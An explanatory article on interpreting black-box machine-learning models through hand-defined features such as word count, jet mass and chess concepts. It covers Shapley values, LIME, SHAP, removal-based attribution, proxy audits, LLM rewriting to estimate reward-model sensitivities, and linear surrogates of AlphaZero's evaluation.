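# Explaining black-box predictions with hand-defined, computable features

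## What a hand-defined feature is and what an explanation does with it

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a text, a row of a table or an image, and returns an output, such as a grade or a probability. Many models compute the output using millions of internal numbers that nobody can interpret. One family of explanation methods doesn't use those numbers. It treats the model as a *black box*, written $f$, which an investigator can run on inputs to record the outputs. The explanation instead uses quantities that a person has picked because they mean something to its readers, such as the length of an essay or the mass of a particle jet. Researchers have explained models this way in child welfare, surgery, chess and particle physics.

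Such a quantity is a *hand-defined feature*. If $x$ is an input and $f(x)$ the model's output for it, a hand-defined feature is a second function, $c$, that a person writes or chooses and that turns the same input into a number $c(x)$. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, use this definition for what they call concepts. It leaves open whether $c$ is simple, and whether the model computes anything like it. Three examples will come back later:

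- **Word count.** The input is a string of characters and $c(x)$ is the number of words in it.
- **"The side to move has both bishops."** A chess player starts with one bishop on the light squares and one on the dark. Here $c(x)$ is 1 if the player whose turn it is still has both, and 0 otherwise.
- **Jet mass.** A jet is a narrow spray of particles that a collider's detector records as deposits in a grid of cells. Physicists combine the sizes of the deposits and the angles between them into one number, the mass.

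The jet example comes from Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson's *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2020). Their classifier takes a grid of 32 by 32 cells and separates jets from a W boson, a heavy particle, from jets from ordinary quarks and gluons. Of the six standard quantities they computed, mass was the best single quantity for separating the two kinds of jet, because the masses of W boson jets cluster around the boson's mass of 80.4 gigaelectronvolts.

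Some definitions are less clear-cut than the one for bishops. Mobility, the freedom of a player's pieces to move, is also a function of the position, but the programmer has to decide how to score that freedom, and two programmers may well write different functions under the same name.

### Variables that a model receives, that a person defines and that training produces

A model's input numbers are seldom the ones a person would choose. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives each position as 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, or 7,616 numbers in total. Most record whether a certain kind of piece is on a certain square, now or in one of the seven preceding positions. An image model receives colour values for pixels, and a language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words encoded as numbers.

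Training then produces new variables. AlphaZero's network holds 16,384 intermediate values after each of its main blocks, and no programmer decided what any of them should represent. Du, Liu and Hu (2018) write in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* that features engineers build by hand are mostly interpretable, while the representations deep networks learn from raw data usually are not.

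A hand-defined feature differs from both in that a person fixes its formula, and can do so before the model exists. The same word count can therefore help explain any number of essay graders. The feature adds no information, since anyone who has $x$ can compute $c(x)$, and it usually discards a lot. For example, all 500-word essays have the same word count, whatever they are about.

With tabular data, a model's inputs can already be hand-defined features. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model that gives reports of possible child abuse a risk score from 1 to 20. Its inputs are more than 400 features that people had already built from demographic, criminal and welfare records, so an explanation can use the model's own columns. But the form the model needs differs slightly from the form a social worker screening the reports can use.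 The model needs a separate true-or-false column for each category, and numbers on a common scale. Screeners preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE", and they thought of age in stages such as infant, toddler and teenager.

### Why people explain in their own quantities

A single pixel or chessboard square means almost nothing alone, and a list of 7,616 small credits would be useless even if every one were correct. Experts also have quantities they already know how to check. Faucett and colleagues argue that if physicists can restate a network's strategy in a few of these quantities, they can verify that it rests on real physics rather than a flaw in the simulated training data. They can also calibrate each quantity separately, which is much harder for a thousand raw cells.

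Zytek and colleagues argue more broadly that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They base this on their experience in five fields, not on a controlled comparison. Some of their cases suggest that having a person define the features is not enough to make them interpretable. The child-welfare features were all hand-selected and in plain language, yet they caused most of the confusion and distrust among screeners. One expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the risk score, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. Security analysts got more from raw network logs than from features summarizing them, and surgeons found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals, such as the pulse. The right quantities therefore depend on the reader, and are sometimes the raw data.

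The separation between a model's inputs and the terms of its explanation goes back at least to LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced to explain single predictions with a simple local model. A text classifier might work on word embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers, while the explanation uses only the presence or absence of each word. For images, the explanation uses patches of similar pixels instead of colour values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) kept the separation in SHAP, a framework for dividing a prediction among features. The paper calls the terms of the explanation "simplified inputs" and maps them back to an input the model can process. In both methods, the terms are on-off switches for parts of one particular input. Hand-defined features in the sense used here are a wider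 class, since they include quantities such as jet mass, which is not a part of the input that can be switched off.

Ribeiro and colleagues also saw the main danger, which is that the features may be unable to describe what the model is doing. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", an explanation in terms of image patches is easy to read but cannot describe this behavior, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. Even a well-chosen *feature list*, the whole set of hand-defined features in which someone writes an explanation, can have a milder form of this problem. The six standard jet quantities together, for example, fell slightly short of the network's accuracy.

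### Attributions and the Shapley value

An *attribution* is the amount of one prediction that an explanation credits to one feature. Most methods in later sections are additive. They start from a baseline, often the model's average output, and divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline among the features.

A feature's contribution depends on which other features have already been counted. Suppose a model scores essays from 0 to 100, and one essay is long and has few spelling errors. The average score is 50 over all essays, 62 among essays of the same length, 56 among essays with the same number of errors, and 74 among essays that match in both respects. If length is counted first, it adds 12 points and the error count adds another 12. If the error count is counted first, it adds only 6 points and length then adds 18.

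| Order | Credit to length | Credit to error count |
|---|---|---|
| Length, then errors | 62 − 50 = 12 | 74 − 62 = 12 |
| Errors, then length | 74 − 56 = 18 | 56 − 50 = 6 |
| Average | 15 | 9 |

The bottom row holds the *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is its added contribution averaged over all orders in which the features could come in. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In general, let $N$ be a list of $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the value that the explanation assigns to a subset $S$ of them. In the example $v$ of the empty set is 50 and $v$ of both features is 74. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

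$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, both fractions are one half, so the formula gives the plain averages in the table. Ten features already have 1,024 subsets, so practical methods sample or use shortcuts.

The two credits, 15 and 9, add up to 24, the difference between 50 and 74. The model's score for this particular essay may not be 74. If it is 77, length and error count can't account for the other 3 points, because other essays with the same two values got different scores. This remainder is called the *residual*. SHAP usually has no residual, because switching on all the simplified inputs restores the original input exactly.

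Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The credits sum to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes so that its contribution grows or stays the same. The theorem applies only once $v$ is fixed and gives no basis for choosing $v$, though it is often taken as a reason to trust the numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

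### Correlation and R²

The *correlation* between two quantities measures how closely they follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the pairs of values lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if no straight line helps much to predict one from the other. Two quantities can be related even if their correlation is zero. For example, if a grader penalises very short and very long essays equally, length may have no correlation with the score but still determine a good part of it.

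*R²*, the share of variance explained, measures how well a set of predictions $\hat y$ reproduces a set of numbers $y$ with mean $\bar y$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}.$$

The denominator is the total squared error from always guessing the mean. Suppose a model gives four essays 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and a rule based on length predicts 45, 50, 55 and 70. Guessing the mean of 55 gives a squared error of 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500, while the rule gives 25 + 0 + 25 + 0 = 50, so R² is 1 − 50/500 = 0.9. R² is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a rule that does no better than guessing the mean, and it can be negative on new inputs. For a straight line fitted by least squares to a single feature, R² on the fitted data is the square of the correlation, so a feature with a correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance.

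Here $y$ is normally the model's output, not the true value. A high R² then means that the features reproduce the model's scores, including its mistakes. It does not mean that the model computes those features. McGrath and colleagues give the same caution about their use of R² on AlphaZero, since the method measures correlation, not causation.

### Changing a quantity and knowing it

The "importance" of a quantity can mean either how changing it affects the output or what knowing it lets one infer about the output. These two meanings lead to different choices of $v$, and so to different Shapley values from the same formula.

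For features that the model receives directly, the question about change leads to *interventional attribution*. To compute $v(S)$, we keep the features in $S$ at their actual values, fill in the others from randomly drawn cases, and average the model's outputs. The question about knowledge leads to *conditional attribution*, where $v(S)$ is the average output among cases that share the values in $S$, as in the essay example. The two methods agree when the features are independent of each other, but generally differ otherwise.

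Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the difference on health-survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). Interventional attribution gives BMI zero credit, while conditional attribution gives it some credit and takes some away from the other features. This happens because BMI is a *proxy*, a feature that the model doesn't use but that correlates with features it does use.

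Suppose a model's output is twice a person's waist measurement. Waist and BMI are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.8. Someone scores 1 on both, so the output is 2. Changing BMI alone doesn't change the output, so the interventional credits are 2 for waist and 0 for BMI. BMI does get credit if the calculation instead uses the average output among people with the same BMI. People with a BMI of 1 have an average waist of 0.8, if the relation is a straight line, so their average output is 1.6. BMI therefore adds 1.6 when it is considered before waist and nothing when it is considered after, which averages to 0.8. Waist gets the remaining 1.2.

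Researchers have disagreed about which answer is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, hold that only the interventional version correctly represents dropping a feature, and that SHAP's theoretical justification in terms of conditional averages is mistaken. Chen and colleagues think it depends on the purpose. With a model of loan defaults, they reset applicants' features to the average one by one, in the order of their attributions, and the predicted risk fell much further under the interventional order. This is nearly true by definition, since in a linear model a feature's interventional credit equals the change in output from such a reset. In a more informative test, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model and ranked the genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.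 Part of its advantage came from the model, which tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group and ignore the rest. Interventional attribution gained some of the same advantage when used with a model that spreads its weights more evenly.

The purpose view seems better, and Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) generalise it in *Null importance* by asking what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. A feature can be irrelevant because the model's output never varies with it, because it carries no information about the outcome, or because intervening on it in the world would have no effect. Each of these can hold without the others. If a lender's model ignores ethnicity, then ethnicity is irrelevant in the first sense, but the lender's decisions may still differ between ethnic groups.

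The question about knowledge applies to hand-defined features almost unchanged. If the feature is word count, one can gather inputs with the same word count and average the model's outputs. The question about change is harder to pose because word count is not a separate part of the input. Raising it requires adding particular words, which have their own meaning, spelling and grammar.

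## Changing a feature in the input and watching the prediction

The most direct way to find out whether a model depends on a feature is to change the feature and run the model again. LIME and SHAP both do this. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, illustrate LIME's procedure with a photograph that an image classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%:

1. Software divides the photograph into 11 segments. Each segment has a switch, which is 1 if the segment is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so a row of eleven 1s describes the original photograph.
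2. LIME draws many rows of eleven 0s and 1s at random.
3. It turns each row back into a photograph by painting over the hidden segments, each in its own average colour.
4. It runs the classifier on every altered photograph and records the probability of "Eskimo dog".
5. It gives each altered photograph a weight, which is larger the more the photograph resembles the original.
6. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the switches. The coefficient of each switch is the attribution of its segment.

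The linear model is a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to reproduce the black box's outputs. To write the procedure as a formula, let $z$ be a row of switches, $h_x(z)$ the input built from it, and $\pi_x(z)$ its weight. LIME looks for the surrogate $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h_x(z))-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

The sum is small if the surrogate's outputs are close to the model's on the altered inputs. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, such as the number of nonzero coefficients, to keep the explanation short.

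The explanation uses a row of 1s and 0s, which the function $h_x$ converts into an input the model can process. Lundberg and Lee define the function separately for each kind of data. For text, a 1 keeps a word's original count and a 0 sets the count to zero. For images, a 1 keeps a segment's pixels and a 0 replaces them with an average colour. The subscript $x$ indicates that the function depends on the original input. A row of eleven 1s contains no information about what the photograph shows, so $h_x$ can restore the photograph exactly only because it stores the original.

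SHAP can use the same regression with different weights. In the dog example, LIME's usual formula gives a weight of 0.98 to a photograph with one hidden segment and 0.02 to a photograph with only one visible segment. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns Shapley values if $\Omega$ is zero and the weight of a row with $k$ of its $M$ switches on is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

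With 11 segments, this weight is 0.09 when exactly one segment is hidden or exactly one is visible, and less than 0.001 when five are visible. It is infinite when all segments are visible or all are hidden, which forces the credits to add up exactly. LIME's weights are heuristic and don't guarantee this, so the two methods can give different attributions for the same model, segments and $h_x$.

A linear surrogate also assumes that the effects of the segments add up. LIME gave the two most important segments of the dog photograph coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the probability was 77%, and also revealing the second raised it to only 81%, far less than a coefficient of 0.3 suggests. Sokol and Flach attribute this to the dependence between neighbouring segments, which a linear model cannot represent.

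### The way back from a feature to an input

Step 3 is the hard one for hand-defined features. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) states that each description must correspond to exactly one input, or the explanation will contain unnecessary randomness. Features that record which words or image segments are present meet this requirement, as long as the investigator fixes what replaces a hidden segment.

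Switching on even a simple feature such as "age between 30 and 45" doesn't determine an exact age. LIME draws one at random from a normal distribution fitted to the data in that range, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ. For tables, Sokol and colleagues suggest drawing complete rows first, then computing the range features from them. This only requires converting inputs to features, which is always possible.

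Most computed quantities are much further from having a unique way back. Many different grids of detector cells have a jet mass of 80 gigaelectronvolts, and one can raise the mass of a jet by enlarging its deposits or by moving them apart. The same problem arises with word count. As an illustration, suppose a grader gives a 200-word answer 70 points, and an investigator wants to know how much of this is due to length. The investigator cuts the answer to 100 words in four ways:

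| Cut | Word count | Score | Apparent effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the second half, with the conclusion | 100 | 45 | −25 |
| Delete every second sentence | 100 | 38 | −32 |
| Reword every sentence more tightly | 100 | 66 | −4 |
| Delete an anecdote that is beside the point | 100 | 74 | +4 |

All four answers have the same word count, yet the "effect of length" ranges from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 4. The average is a loss of 14.25 points, but that depends on having tried these four cuts once each. The grader may not respond to length at all, since it could produce the same scores by checking whether there is a conclusion and whether the sentences follow from each other.

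A feature's definition doesn't determine the effect of changing it. An investigator also has to specify a rule for editing the input, and the result is the effect of that rule. Similarly, a medical researcher testing the effect of losing ten kilograms would have to specify whether the patients diet, exercise or have surgery.

### Features that cannot move separately

A second difficulty arises when the definitions of two features tie them together. The features that McGrath and colleagues programmed for AlphaZero include whether a side can capture the opposing queen, whether the side to move is in check, and whether a side's queen is pinned to its king, meaning that the queen stands between the king and an enemy piece that would otherwise attack the king.

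Suppose Black is to move in a position with a White rook on e1, the Black queen on e5 and the Black king on e8. The rest of the e-file is empty, and no other White piece attacks the queen. The feature "White can capture the queen" is then 1, and "Black is in check" is 0. We could try to set the first feature to 0 by moving the queen. If the queen stays on the e-file, the rook can still capture it. If it leaves the file, the rook attacks the king, and "Black is in check" becomes 1.

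Other edits avoid the check but change something else. Removing the rook ends the pin and reduces White's material by five points. Putting a pawn between the rook and the queen also ends the pin. To keep the queen pinned but safe from capture without putting Black in check, the position would need something more, such as a second pin that stops the rook from moving. LIME would be as likely to sample the combination of pinned and safe from capture as any other.

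If the investigator uses only positions in which the queen moves, the regression can't separate the two features, because "can capture" always equals 1 minus "in check". Call their coefficients $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\phi_0+a\cdot\text{capture}+b\cdot\text{check}=(\phi_0+b)+(a-b)\cdot\text{capture},$$

so the data determine only the difference $a-b$. If it is 0.3, one can give all of it to the capture ($a=0.3$, $b=0$) or all of it to the check ($a=0$, $b=-0.3$), and both fit equally well. LIME's usual fitting method, ridge regression, penalises the squares of the coefficients and would therefore choose an even split, 0.15 and −0.15. That split comes from the penalty and says nothing about the model.

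McGrath and colleagues write that the best available way to study a concept's causal effect requires a program that generates inputs with a chosen value of the concept. Such a program would let researchers go from a feature value to an input, though it still couldn't generate positions that the rules of chess exclude.

### Altered inputs unlike the training data

An altered input can also be possible but unlike anything in the training data. No training example constrained the model's output for such an input, so the output depends largely on how the model extrapolates.

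Suppose that in a set of house sales the number of rooms is always proportional to the floor area. One model computes prices from the area and another from the number of rooms. They agree on every house in the data but disagree about a one-room house the size of a mansion. If the investigator changes area and rooms separately, the two models get different attributions. These attributions correctly describe what each model computes, but they differ only because of houses unlike any in the data, so the difference doesn't help explain the prices of ordinary houses.

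SHAP's approximations can create unrealistic inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through conditional averages, which are hard to compute. They therefore assume that the features are independent, so they can fill in missing values from the data as a whole. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can fill in averages. When the features are correlated, both shortcuts can produce rows like a one-room mansion.

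The same concern led McGrath and colleagues to avoid the common approach of measuring how the output responds to tiny changes in the input numbers. Nearly all of AlphaZero's inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and its training never included a position with 0.01 of a bishop on a square. They instead measured how the network's internal values varied with the pieces in 1.4 million real positions from grandmaster games.

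### How the method of removal shapes the result

For images, the colour used to hide segments can by itself change the explanation. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) hid all but one segment of the dog photograph. When they painted each hidden segment in its average colour, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77%, and when they painted them all black, it was 9%. Average colours leave the borders between differently coloured areas visible, so the outline of the dog can survive. The classifier may therefore have been getting information from segments that were supposed to be hidden, which casts some doubt on the earlier explanation for why the second segment added so little.

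They tested the effect on 100 randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They divided each photograph into 5 to 40 segments, hid random selections of them, and measured how much the probability of the original label changed. Filling the hidden segments with their average colours changed it less than any of the other seven options, and the gap grew with the number of segments, because a small segment is often close to a single colour already. The six fixed colours, from black to pink, and a random colour for each segment all had similar effects.

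Sokol and Flach conclude that investigators should avoid average colours. The experiment supports this if the aim is to remove information. It doesn't establish that painting regions black gives the right attribution, because a larger change in the output could come from the missing content or from the unnatural patches. All seven other options produce such patches, so their agreement doesn't show which of the two causes the larger change.

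For tabular data, the investigator has to divide numerical features into ranges. LIME's switch for a number is 1 if the value lies in the same range as in the case being explained, and 0 otherwise. This merges all the other ranges into one, so the coefficient depends on how the sample is spread across them. For example, a model might output 0.1 for values below 5 and 0.9 for all higher values, with the ranges "below 5", "5 to 7" and "above 7", and a case with a value of 6. With a single feature and equal weights, the coefficient is the average output inside the case's range minus the average outside it. If the sample has as many values below 5 as above 7, the outside average is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.4. If nine in ten of the outside values are below 5, the outside average is 0.18 and the coefficient rises to 0.72, even though the model and the case are the same. Sokol and Flach derive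 this dependence for two features and point out that someone could use it to manipulate an explanation.

They recommend choosing the ranges with a decision tree, which splits the data where the outcome changes. On four standard data sets, they compared these splits with LIME's default of four ranges per feature, each holding a quarter of the data. For Boston house prices, a tree with 80 regions grouped similar outcomes better than 441 regions built from the default ranges. They used the true outcomes instead of a black box's predictions, so the comparison tests the splitting method but doesn't directly test explanations of a model.

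*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a general account of these decisions. It shows that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, all simulate removing features and differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the results. The behaviour can be a single prediction or the model's error over a whole data set. The summary can be a Shapley value, a linear model's coefficient or the change after removing one feature. The choices are independent, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee recombined them to build more than 60 new methods. The table lists several ways to remove features. In it, $S$ is the set of features that stay, $x_S$ their values, and $\bar S$ the set of removed features.

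| Replacement for the removed features | Value for the subset $S$ | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value, such as zero or grey | $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ | The value may mean something to the model |
| Values drawn from the whole data set | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$ | Creates unrealistic combinations |
| Values from cases that share $x_S$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | Hard to estimate, and gives credit to proxies |
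| None, with a new model trained on $S$ | $f_S(x_S)$ | Describes many models instead of one |

Covert and colleagues also propose that a procedure counts as removing a feature only if the feature's original value no longer affects the result. Blurring part of an image fails this test because a large shape, such as a mountain, is still visible. LIME for tables also fails because it replaces a number with one from a different range, so the replacement depends on the original. By the same standard, painting a segment in its own average colour is incomplete removal, since the colour comes from the hidden pixels.

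They argue that the conditional average, in the third row, is the only option consistent with the rules of probability. This doesn't settle whether an explanation should credit proxies. But the conditional average is practical for hand-defined features because it doesn't require altered inputs, so there is no need to turn a changed word count back into text. Cohort Shapley, for example, averages over real cases that resemble the one to be explained.

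### Removing what the other inputs reveal

Changing one input can miss an influence that passes through other inputs. In redlining, lenders left race out of their decisions but used the postal code, which in a segregated city reveals much the same thing. Scrambling the race column would not change the predictions of such a lender's model. Deleting the postal code as well would remove legitimate information about the property.

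In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) instead edit the other inputs just enough that nobody can infer race from them. They then run the unchanged model on the edited data. The *indirect influence* of race is the model's accuracy on the original data minus its accuracy on the edited data.

The procedure edits one column at a time. Suppose a lending model uses the average house price in an applicant's neighbourhood. Three applicants from one group live where the averages are 100,000, 120,000 and 140,000 dollars, and three from another group live where they are 160,000, 180,000 and 200,000. The procedure pairs applicants of equal rank and gives both the midpoint of their two values, so each group ends up with 130,000, 150,000 and 170,000. The price no longer indicates the group, but the order within each group stays the same. With more than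 two groups, the procedure uses the median at each rank. It can also move the values only part of the way, to show how accuracy changes as the information is gradually removed.

The audit credits proxies by design, so it is closer to conditional than to interventional attribution, even though it changes the inputs. It also doesn't require choosing a new value for the feature under study, so it is appealing for features that the model doesn't receive.

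Adler and colleagues acknowledge that editing columns one by one cannot guarantee removing all of a feature's influence, because several columns together may reveal what none of them reveals alone. Many hand-defined features combine columns in this way. Body mass index, for instance, is weight divided by the square of height, so a model could still recover some of it from the edited weight and height columns together. A second limit is that the score measures accuracy, so a feature that changes many decisions but corrects as many as it spoils has an indirect influence of zero.

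### Language models as editors

For text, a researcher can now ask a language model to make an answer more cheerful, or shorter, and to change nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *RATE* to explain reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers when training it.

GPT-4o, which made the edits, usually changed the requested property but often changed others too. It corrected typing errors in nearly every text without being asked. In one test, the researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant, and the others to begin with a vowel. The reward model gave one review with added errors a score of −7.6, and gave its rewritten version, which began with a consonant and had no errors, −5.6. A simple comparison would suggest that starting with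 a vowel lowers the score by two points, although the first letter should make almost no difference.

Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typing errors, and the review still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of zero. If $R$ is the reward model's score and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of text $y$ that sets the property to $w$, the estimate for a text that has the property is

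$$R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr).$$

Averaged over many reviews, the double rewrite's estimate of the effect stayed near zero no matter how many typing errors were added. The estimates from a single rewrite and from directly comparing the two groups of reviews got steadily worse as errors were added. The pattern was similar for the effect of length on a classifier that detects positive reviews, although the single rewrite's error was small in that case.

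Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. In simple comparisons, these models had seemed to strongly favour long answers, but the effect of length was much smaller with the double rewrite. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons.

This conclusion is less certain than the result for initial vowels. The proof that the errors cancel assumes that the editor's unrequested changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the requested change. Corrected typing errors fit these assumptions well. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because an editor has to leave out content to shorten a text and invent some to lengthen it. The estimate may therefore reflect how GPT-4o cuts and pads text, just as the four cuts of the 200-word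 answer gave four effects. Even when the assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average over many texts, so the method doesn't guarantee a reliable attribution for a single prediction.

To check how well rewriting keeps the other properties fixed, Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of chatbot answers and then reversed it back. If nothing else had changed, the scores would have returned to their original distribution, but they shifted noticeably. This check doesn't require anyone to list the other properties in advance, but it detects only changes that affect the score. There is no correct rewrite to compare against, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites is ultimately subjective.

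Other work has the same difficulty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on rewritten answers, which it describes as approximations because producing a text that differs in exactly one property is intractable. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses a language model to make posts more or less angry, and recommends that users validate such edits, for instance with human annotators. It also compares texts that people had already written, such as five-star and one-star product reviews. These are realistic and need no editing, but they can differ in much more than the rating.

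## Predicting the model's output from the features

An investigator who has no good way to edit a feature can leave the inputs as they are and look for a pattern in the model's outputs. This also uses a surrogate model, but the surrogate is fitted to many real inputs instead of altered copies of one:

1. Collect many inputs, for instance 10,000 essays, run the model $f$ on each and record the output.
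2. Compute every feature on the list for every input.
3. Hold out some of the inputs. On the others, find the coefficients that bring the two sides of
$$f(x)\approx b_0+\sum_j b_j\,c_j(x)$$
as close together as possible, usually by minimising the squared errors.
4. Check the surrogate's *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces the model's outputs on the held-out inputs. R² is a common measure.
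5. If the fidelity is high enough for the purpose, read the coefficients.

The investigator computes features from inputs and never has to construct an input to match chosen features. Any quantity that a program can compute can therefore serve as a feature, including jet mass and word count. Nobody has to decide how to shorten an essay to change its word count, and the model never receives an unnatural input. However, the investigator can study only the combinations of features that occur in the data.

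The coefficients also give attributions for single predictions. Feature $j$ gets credit $b_j(c_j(x)-\bar c_j)$, where $\bar c_j$ is the feature's average. Suppose the surrogate for an essay grader is 30 + 0.08 × words − 1.5 × errors, and the average essay has 400 words and 8 errors, for a predicted score of 50. For an essay with 600 words and 4 errors, the surrogate predicts 72. Of the 22-point difference, length accounts for 0.08 × 200 = 16 points and the lower number of errors for 1.5 × 4 = 6. If the grader's actual score is 75, the residual is 3 points.

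### What a coefficient means

A feature's coefficient is the difference in the surrogate's predicted output between two inputs that differ by one unit in that feature and agree on all the other listed features. The coefficient of word count, for example, can also be found with two regressions. The first is a linear regression that predicts word count from the other features, which leaves a residual for each essay, the part of its word count that the regression misses. The second fits a straight line from these residuals to the model's output, and the slope of that line is the coefficient. The coefficient therefore describes how the output differs between essays that are longer and shorter than their other features suggest.

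"Holding the other features fixed" refers only to this comparison of existing inputs, and only to features on the list. If longer essays also contain more examples, and the number of examples isn't on the list, the coefficient of length includes part of the effect of the examples. In the earlier example, where the output is twice a person's waist measurement, a surrogate with both waist and BMI gives them coefficients of 2 and 0, but a surrogate with BMI alone gives it a coefficient of 1.6.

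Correlated features also make the coefficients unstable. If two features and the output are all in standard deviations, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the features' correlations with the output, and $\rho$ is their correlation with each other, the first coefficient is

$$b_1=\frac{r_1-\rho\,r_2}{1-\rho^2},$$

and the second follows by swapping $r_1$ and $r_2$. Suppose an investigator lists both the number of words and the number of sentences, with $\rho=0.9$, and fits the surrogate to two samples of essays.

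| | Correlation of words with score | Correlation of sentences with score | Coefficient of words | Coefficient of sentences | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Second sample | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.37 |

A small change in one correlation reverses the sign of a coefficient, although the fit is about equally good in both samples. Someone who saw only the second sample might conclude that the grader penalises sentences. The two coefficients sum to about 0.6 both times, so the data determine the overall effect of length much more precisely than how it divides between the two features. More data help, but with $\rho=0.9$ the variance of each estimated coefficient is 5.3 times what it would be for uncorrelated features.

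### AlphaZero's evaluation in terms of chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues used this method to track how AlphaZero's evaluation of chess positions changed during training. For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a value between −1 and 1, its prediction of the result for the side to move. When AlphaZero plays, a search program uses these values to look ahead, but they explained only the network.

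Many of their features, or concepts, came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation consists of hand-written sub-scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and other aspects of a position. Most sub-scores have separate values for White and Black, and the researchers focused on the difference. They also programmed 116 functions for narrower facts, such as forks, pins, contested files and details of the pawn structure.

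To predict the network's value, they used small sets of these features in a slightly modified linear surrogate,

$$\hat v(x)=\tanh\Bigl(b+\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x)\Bigr).$$

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, as the network's own last step does. It also gives a weight less effect in a lopsided position. Adding 0.5 to the sum raises the prediction from 0 to 0.46 in an even position, but only from 0.91 to 0.96 if the sum was already 1.5. McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights to 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. They minimised absolute errors because minimising squared errors gave piece weights that were systematically too low. They repeated the fit for versions of the network saved during a million steps of training.

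The first set contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers left out positions where all these differences were zero. After 128,000 steps, the weights had moved close to the values beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight.

The second set contained six Stockfish scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to predict the network's value at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became predictive from about 32,000 steps. Space, which scores control of territory, became predictive late and kept a fairly low weight. Imbalance, which scores combinations of pieces, had a small negative weight.

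Independent evidence supports this order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other numerical results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it understood material better. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main difference he saw was in king safety.

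The individual weights deserve more caution than the order. Imbalance and material both depend on which pieces are on the board, so the negative weight may reflect their overlap, as in the example of words and sentences. The weights also describe associations, so a rising weight for king safety means that, among positions with equal scores on the other five features, the network's values increasingly varied with Stockfish's king-safety score.

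### Rules in features that the user names

A linear surrogate gives each feature one coefficient for all inputs. If exercise affects a model's predictions for smokers but not for other patients, the coefficient for exercise is an average that fits neither group. If-then rules can describe the two groups separately.

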